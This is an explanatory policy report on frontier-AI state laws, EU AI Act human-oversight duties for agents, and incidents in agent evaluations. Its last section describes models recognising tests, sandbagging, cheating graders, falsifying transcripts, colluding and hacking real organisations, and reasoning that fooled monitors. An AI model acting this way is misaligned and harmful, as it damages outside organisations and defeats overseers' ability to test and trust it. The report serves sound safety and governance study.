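The federal government has relied on pledges. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values. NPR reported that the companies also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

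The word "or" lets each company choose an audit and have no outsider test its models. Still, the pledge is notable in Meta's case because Meta refused to sign the EU Code, which requires outside evaluation.

The accord is not legally binding, but state law could give its pledge some legal force. If a large developer includes the pledge in its published framework, California can already fine the company for breaking it, and New York and Illinois will be able to do so once their framework duties apply. A company that falsely claimed to have used an independent evaluator could also violate the ban on misleading statements. The accord does not require developers to include the pledge in their frameworks, and a cautious lawyer might advise against doing so.

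The federal government could also weaken the state laws. The National Law Review reported that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In their 10 November report, Singer and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with how to regulate these models and offered California's experience as evidence for a future federal policy.

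A federal law could replace some of the duties in the states' laws even if it left those laws in force. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of their own. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute required independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in the Illinois act.

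### One release under three state laws

Suppose the company with the weak break-in test has annual revenue of $2 billion and operates in all three states. Its new model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Staff begin using the model in December 2027, and the company releases it on 1 March 2028. In its framework, the company promises outside testing "where appropriate", but it decides that none is needed.

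| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 March 2028 | Transparency report, including the score of 5 out of 50 and the fact that no outsider took part | The same | The same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Outside test of the model | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Risks from internal use | Summary of any assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | The same, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
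| Outside audit | None | None | Annual audit of compliance |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The company can release the model under all three laws. If it has signed the White House Accord, it can present its Illinois auditor as the outsider it promised to work with. If it also sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code, it needs an outside evaluator for cyber offence unless an exemption applies, and a test without tools would not meet the Code's standard for drawing out a model's ability.

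Suppose the company's framework had promised outside evaluators 20 business days and the company gave them four. That would breach the framework in all three states, and the penalties for a single first violation in each could total $3 million, or 0.15% of the company's revenue. A breach of the EU AI Act could bring a fine of up to 3% of revenue, or $60 million.

A developer with the same model but only $200 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a framework, a risk summary or an audit. If it had used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, none of the three state laws would cover the model, although the EU would still presume that the model belonged in the systemic-risk class.

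The Illinois audit of the larger company would come too late to affect the release. If the auditor delivered the report on 15 November 2028, the company would have until 15 December to publish it, more than nine months after the public began using the model.

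## Human oversight after release

An annual audit may take months to find a problem that someone watching the product could notice in an afternoon. The AI Act therefore requires companies to build AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, so that people can supervise them in use. This requirement does not apply to the general-purpose models inside those systems.

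### What people must be able to do

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
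- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

A safe state can be hard to define for an agent. If an agent is moving a customer database between servers, stopping it halfway may do more damage than letting it finish. Its provider has to decide in advance whether the agent should complete the current step or undo it. A hiring tool is easier to stop, but doing so does not recall the rejection emails it has already sent.

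The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. They must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 sets a number of supervisors only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The article does not specify how quickly supervisors must be able to react.

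*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. On this reading, a recruiter who signs every rejection but cannot reverse one does not provide oversight, while an engineer who watches only some of an agent's steps might, if they can stop the agent in time.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and companies that use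 one to help choose staff must tell applicants.

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If an employer expects a recruiter to process 200 applications a day, a warning on the screen is unlikely to make the recruiter more careful. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could be read to include enough time, but the article does not mention workload.

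### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure;
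- 2 August 2028 for systems that are, or are safety components of, products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The new dates will apply even if the other standards are still missing.

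Article 14 covers a system that reaches the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 until it made such a change. That exemption may be short, because companies often replace the model inside an agent with a newer one, which could count as a significant change. A provider could argue that the design is the same because the purpose and interface have not changed, while an authority could answer that the agent now behaves differently.

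### Agents outside the high-risk class

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and autonomy alone does not make it high-risk. A simple program that ranks CVs is therefore high-risk, while an agent that can spend money, delete files and write to customers for days without supervision may not be. When the European Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its answers to common questions. That estimate is too old to show how many of today's agents are exempt.

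The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow the gap. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promoted them. DLA Piper (2026) calls this in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and other listed uses.

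The draft also addresses two ways of avoiding the rules. A provider might split a hiring agent into one program that reads CVs, another that ranks them and a third that writes to applicants. Slaughter and May report that the Commission would classify the combination as a single system. They also report that involving a person does not change the classification, so an employer could not avoid the rules by having a recruiter click "confirm". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* limits this second point to cases where the person cannot actually overturn the output. Slaughter and May's account fits better with a test based on purpose.

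These guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in their final form. They would also do little about an agent that a company sells only for an unlisted purpose, such as maintaining software.

Some rules still apply to such an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and to the transparency rules for agents that deal with people. Separate obligations apply to the model inside the agent, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. But none of these rules requires the company using the agent to appoint someone who can stop it.

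### What companies must hand down the chain

A firm that builds an agent on another company's model needs to know how the model fails before it can design useful oversight. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to supply documentation that explains what the model can and cannot do and helps the firm meet its own duties.

Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and how it interacts with outside software. It also covers the technical means needed for integration and, where applicable, information about the training data. It does not expressly require evaluation results or advice on how to interrupt the model during a long task. A firm building a hiring agent could still argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without error rates. Open-source models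 are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

The firm has a stronger claim if its own product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the firm and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The firm could use this agreement to ask for notice before the model changes, or for a way to cancel requests that are still running. But a start-up may have little bargaining power against a large AI developer. The AI Office can recommend voluntary contract terms, but the paragraph on those terms mentions tools, services, components and processes, not models.

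Article 25 also makes a company further down the chain the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Companies may do the last of these without realising it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs.

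A personnel department might turn the AI office assistant it already uses into a high-risk system under the EU AI Act by writing a page of instructions for it. The department would then have to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, prepare technical documentation, register the system and meet Article 14's design requirements for human oversight. The assistant's original provider would have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

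However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The personnel department could then have all of a provider's duties without much of the information it needs to fulfil them. If the original provider had advertised the assistant for hiring, the draft guidelines would support the view that the assistant was high-risk from the start.

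### Who can stop a hiring agent and a software agent

Suppose a hospital group buys an agent that ranks job applicants and sends out invitations and rejections. The software firm that built the agent is the provider, so it must give the group a way to pause the agent and reverse its decisions, for instance by holding each rejection for a day. The group must assign a trained recruiter with the authority to use these controls. The recruiter should not need the firm's permission to stop the agent. The developer of the underlying model may be able to cut off access to the model, but Article 14 does not require the developer to supervise the group's hiring.

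An online retailer uses a different agent to install updates, change settings and restart servers. This use is not on the Annex III list, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. The retailer will probably want to be able to stop the agent, but neither article requires it to choose a supervisor, train that person or keep logs. If an electricity company used the same agent as a safety component of its grid, the agent would be high-risk.

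| | Hiring agent | Retailer's software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Documentation for the software firm, plus a written agreement on information and technical access | Documentation for the software firm |
| Firm that builds the agent | Must let people monitor, override and stop it | No duty under Article 14 |
| Organisation that uses it | Must assign a competent person with authority, and suspend use if a risk appears | No duty under Article 26 |
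| Person best placed to stop it | Recruiter | Engineer on duty, if the retailer has given them the authority |

A stop button in the agent's own window may not be enough in either case. The agent may have started jobs on other machines that continue after it stops, or another copy may be using the same password. The engineer on duty also needs to be able to cancel those jobs and revoke the agent's access. The recruiter probably can't do this alone, so the hospital has to make sure someone in its IT department can.

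### Approval, monitoring and review

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 14 into practical checks, including whether an operator can take control at any time, whether people can supervise the system and intervene, and whether the system records its actions. A company can have people approve each of an agent's actions in advance, monitor the agent while it acts, or review its actions afterwards.

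If people must approve every action an AI agent takes, a fast agent needs too many reviewers. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day without a break. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 14,400 actions in that time, so it would need 15 reviewers. It would also have to wait for each approval, which would remove most of the benefit of using it.

Thirty seconds may be enough to check a changed setting, but not to check a long CV or several hundred lines of code. At three minutes per application, a recruiter could check only 160 in an eight-hour day, so 4,000 applications would take 25 working days.

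*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". But this may not satisfy even the letter, because Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system *effectively*, and a reviewer who has to click through hundreds of requests may not be able to.

With monitoring, the agent acts without waiting, and software alerts a person to anything unusual. If 1% of the 14,400 actions trigger an alert, the person receives 144 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 12 hours, so even this arrangement needs more than one supervisor. The agent can take 30 more actions while someone spends a minute trying to understand an alert, so it is safer if an alert also pauses the agent.

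Later review cannot prevent the first mistake, and a small sample can easily miss it. If the retailer checks a random 5% of actions, it has a 5% chance of seeing any particular harmful one and about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one of 20. But review can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single case. Each rejection by the hiring agent may look reasonable, and only the totals would show that it rejected older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones.

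A sensible arrangement would combine prior approval, monitoring and later review, choosing between them by how easily someone could undo the action. An engineer would have to approve an agent's deletion of a database, but would let it restart a test server under monitoring and would study the logs each week. A recruiter would have to approve borderline rejections and would compare rejection rates between groups every month.

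### How well people supervise

Experiments on hiring give little reason to expect that a recruiter will notice a biased agent. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the Centre concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

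Wilson, Sim and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, with equally qualified white and non-white men among the applicants. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose the two groups at about the same rate. When the advice strongly favoured one group, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases. These participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, but the Joint Research Centre's result suggests that professionals might not do much better.

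Expertise helps in some settings. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. Article 26's competence requirement is therefore justified, but a deployer can't assume a competent person will catch most of a system's errors.

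All three experiments tested separate judgements, but the supervisor of an agent has to follow a long series of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides field data on this from users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

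The most likely explanation is that people switch from approving actions to monitoring them as they learn what the agent does well. Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. At that rate, users would approve 893 of the 960 requests in the earlier calculation. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most requests may be harmless. The figures also do not show how many harmful actions users caught, or how many of their interruptions were necessary. They come from the company that sells the agent, and its users are often programmers who can read its work. People without that expertise, such as recruiters, may find it harder to tell when an agent has made a mistake.

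### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Requiring human oversight could do harm if supervisors miss many errors, because the requirement could make a bad system look safe. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies. He found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore give governments a reason to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to the staff who operate the system.

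Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A public hospital that wanted an AI hiring agent, for example, would have to test whether its recruiters could spot biased rankings before relying on them for oversight.

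The AI Act addresses part of this criticism. It sets other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy, and Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those are met. The draft guidelines would also stop a company from using a human supervisor to avoid those requirements. But the Act does not require the kind of evidence Green wanted. Although a provider must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, Article 14 does not expressly require a test of how many errors real supervisors catch.

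Another response is to accept that supervisors are unreliable and design oversight to compensate for this. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes principles such as collective decisions, limited terms for overseers, and decisions that others can challenge. The requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match applies a similar idea. It may achieve less than it appears to if both people see the same confident suggestion from the machine, because they could make the same mistake.

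Oversight may also have value apart from the errors it catches. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) cites dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. The first three are fair reasons, since a rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person would have decided the same way. But the effect on trust supports Green, because people would trust the system more whether or not the supervisor ever corrected it.

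Green's criticism is strongest where human oversight is the only safeguard. A company that uses an unlisted agent may point to the employee who approves its actions as proof that the agent is safe, although nobody has checked either. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes a similar complaint from an expert named Walter: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

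### How far Article 14 fits agents

Legal scholars disagree about whether an agent can meet the requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. The right to reverse an output makes sense for a ranking, but less so when an agent has already paid a supplier or published a customer's data.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that an agent may evade oversight. An agent with a long-term goal could have a reason to do so if it expected a supervisor to stop it. The paper argues that any technical standard for Article 14 must address this risk. European standards bodies are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If it assumes that a system will always respond to its stop button, it will not help a provider whose agent might try to keep working.

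*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) is more optimistic, proposing design requirements for agents and matching them to the abilities listed in Article 14. "Inspectability" corresponds to understanding and monitoring the agent, while "articulability" makes its output easier to interpret. These features would help a supervisor notice that something was wrong, but matching them to the law's wording does not show that people would notice in time. A provider would have to test that with real supervisors.

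Both sides can be right about different agents. The hiring agent can hold its emails until the recruiter has had time to intervene, so its provider can plausibly comply with Article 14. An agent that trades electricity every few seconds leaves a supervisor no time to intervene before each trade. Its provider would have to limit the agent's actions in advance, for example by capping its trades, and leave the supervisor to decide when to stop it altogether.

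The Commission has not yet explained how it would judge such designs. It has invited bids for technical help in evaluating agents' safety and security. It also plans guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements and is preparing others on how Article 25 divides responsibility between companies. On 16 November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society representatives, discussed whether to advise on agents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies that want to sell a hiring agent in December 2027 are designing its controls now, before the standard for human oversight is finished.

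## What has gone wrong in tests of autonomous agents

A company that designs a stop button or an approval step for an agent needs to know what the agent does when nobody intervenes, and it learns this mainly from tests. In 2025 and 2026, some models recognised that they were being tested, one cheated so often that its testers could not produce a reliable score, and several attacked real organisations while trying to finish an exercise.

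### Models that recognise a test

A test of how a model tends to behave is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than elsewhere, even if it has no plan to deceive.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This suggests that a test may work less well on a finished model than on an early version. A provider that sees an increase this large would have good reason to repeat its earlier tests before release. We can't tell from a single run how fast evaluation awareness grows in other models.

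Outside evaluators have reported the same problem in 2026 models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but without a comparable rate. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A rate based only on a model's written reasoning would probably be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic studied a case from one of its own cyber evaluations, in which the prompt said that Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model treated real websites and companies as parts of a simulation and attacked real systems.

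When Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the real internet, but during the run it had clearly labelled such evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then reran short stretches of the transcript with altered evidence. One set of reruns began just before the model committed to its most harmful plan. When the signs of a real target were stronger, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the model was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way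 to carry out the plan.

When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 tests with stronger evidence that the target was real, the evidence changed the model's writing far more than its actions. That makes it a weak excuse for a harmful action in a simulation to say that the model had identified the scenario as a simulation. The experiment was limited, because the reruns covered only a few turns and used invented evidence, and Anthropic relied on AI graders to classify the results.

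Newer models are harder to judge. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The replication doesn't show whether they had simply recognised an exercise or would also attack real companies if they mistook a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

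### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could make a model look too weak to need strong safeguards. The Code requires testers to minimise this risk, but most of the evidence that models can sandbag comes from situations researchers designed to provoke it. In 2024, for example, Apollo Research found that several models gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill. This shows that models can sandbag when given a reason to, but not how often they do so without one.

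Researchers have also tested how well they can detect models that hide their abilities. In a 2025 exercise at AISI, one team trained some models to do this, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training a model on a correct example restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that had not been hiding anything. Fine-tuning is therefore better at revealing what a model can do than at proving that it underperformed on purpose. The experiment by Che and colleagues supports the first point, since fine-tuning recovered knowledge that prompts could not.

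The ordinary models in the 2026 incidents mostly tried to raise their scores by forbidden means, which is the opposite of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). This is only partly reassuring, because the agents in OpenAI's July test also showed some of the skills that sandbagging would require. They reasoned at length about how an automatic scorer would judge them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

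The falsified parts were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used, and that the agents mostly tried to fool the automatic graders and made little effort to mislead people. An evaluator who had only a transcript, and no independent record of what the agent did, would have more reason to worry.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can help, but that reasoning can also mislead them. Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on the transcripts of its three main incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

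A test that finds no deception can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this possibility impossible to rule out in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

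### Tasks longer than the tests

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To estimate this horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and measures how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

This still produced a usable estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Newer models are too capable for METR's suite to measure well, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Even a perfect score on those five would be weak evidence of how a model performs on other long tasks, since a model that succeeds on 55% of such tasks would solve all five about one time in 20.

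GPT-5.6 Sol added a second difficulty. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the rules of the task. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
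|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. On ten long tasks, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives 50%, but from only six tasks. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks by leaving out cheating attempts, which is why the upper limit of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

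None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may hide some of the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considered none of the figures robust, and noted that the wording of the prompts can also affect how much a model cheats.

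METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability. That judgement was reasonable, but it depended on the developer's own evidence and on the trend continuing.

The same problem would affect a company that used time horizons to define its risk tiers under the Code. If a tier began at 40 hours, Sol would fall well below or far above it depending on the scoring method. Few companies would choose a safety margin wide enough to cover estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

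Testers can't avoid the problem by using many short tasks, because agents may behave differently as a task goes on. In its July test, OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe the limits of their environment and join in unauthorised communication. Task difficulty also mattered. The 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other.

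The Mythos 5 run, which took almost 1,900 actions, shows a similar change within a single agent. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was later close to zero for a long stretch. A tester who stopped after 100 actions would have seen the model usually acknowledge the possibility.

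Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the task immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A provider that tests whether an agent follows an instruction in short conversations could therefore overestimate how well it will follow the same instruction over a day of work. This supports the Code's requirement to give evaluators enough computing power for long runs.

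### Tests that reached outsiders

The break-in at Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of whether models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work in its products so it could measure the models' full ability. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents nonetheless sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

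OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Both accounts describe cheating, but they suggest different fixes. Hiding the answers more carefully would remove the motive OpenAI describes but do little to stop agents from trying to trick the scorer.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity in a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, and two days later it resumed cyber testing. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected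 it to Hugging Face the next day. In its report, OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) said the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

The outside investigation covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. It also did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI had withdrawn the internal research model responsible for most of the activity, and the investigators could not run it.

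OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that this review had missed, including those of a seventh such run, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. All seven runs took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular, and in all of them the models had internet access despite being told in the prompt that they did not.

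Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into one company's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

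AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case that the UK institute itself found on 28 July. The institute had run a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said that human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation also disclosed further cases on 28 July.

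Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do the same elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

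The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided the runs evenly. A model that misbehaves a quarter of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

### Faulty tests and faulty models

In each case the testers made mistakes, and the models also behaved in ways that those mistakes do not fully explain.

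| Tester | Problem with the test | Behaviour of the models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation failed; no model had ever solved 22% of the tasks; staff let earlier activity continue | Agents worked together to cheat, and joined an attack they recognised as outside their task |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Internet left open by mistake; prompts denied this and set no limits on where to search | Models explained away signs that targets were real, or attacked a company they knew was real |
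| AISI | Internet left open on purpose with no purpose-built monitoring; some prompts made the task look impossible within its scope | Agents targeted real people, in some runs even though they could have solved the task as intended |

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After reruns and other experiments, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

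The later view is better supported, at least for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 is a less clear case because it wrongly assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented its incident. They would have been less dependable for Mythos 5, which often carried on a few turns after a reminder.

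Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, tried to escape oversight or worked together. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment. Both organisations had removed safeguards that come with commercial products, and Anthropic says its product filters would have blocked its three main incidents.

OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software from its products. If that finding holds, testing only the product would have revealed very little of this behaviour, while testing the model without those instructions and software would exaggerate the danger to ordinary customers. Evaluators need both tests because developers also use models internally without all the product safeguards, as OpenAI did.

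None of Anthropic's pre-release audits had warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one, which will help it recognise the same problem in future models, but other combinations of conditions that nobody has thought of could still produce surprises. The Code's requirement for open-ended testing addresses this gap in principle, though it can't guarantee that testers will find them.

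### New rules for running tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause. By 31 August it had also allowed outside evaluators to resume cyber tests of unreleased models, on conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

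- run cyber tests in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation;
- look for weaknesses in that environment beforehand, including by having the model try to escape under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
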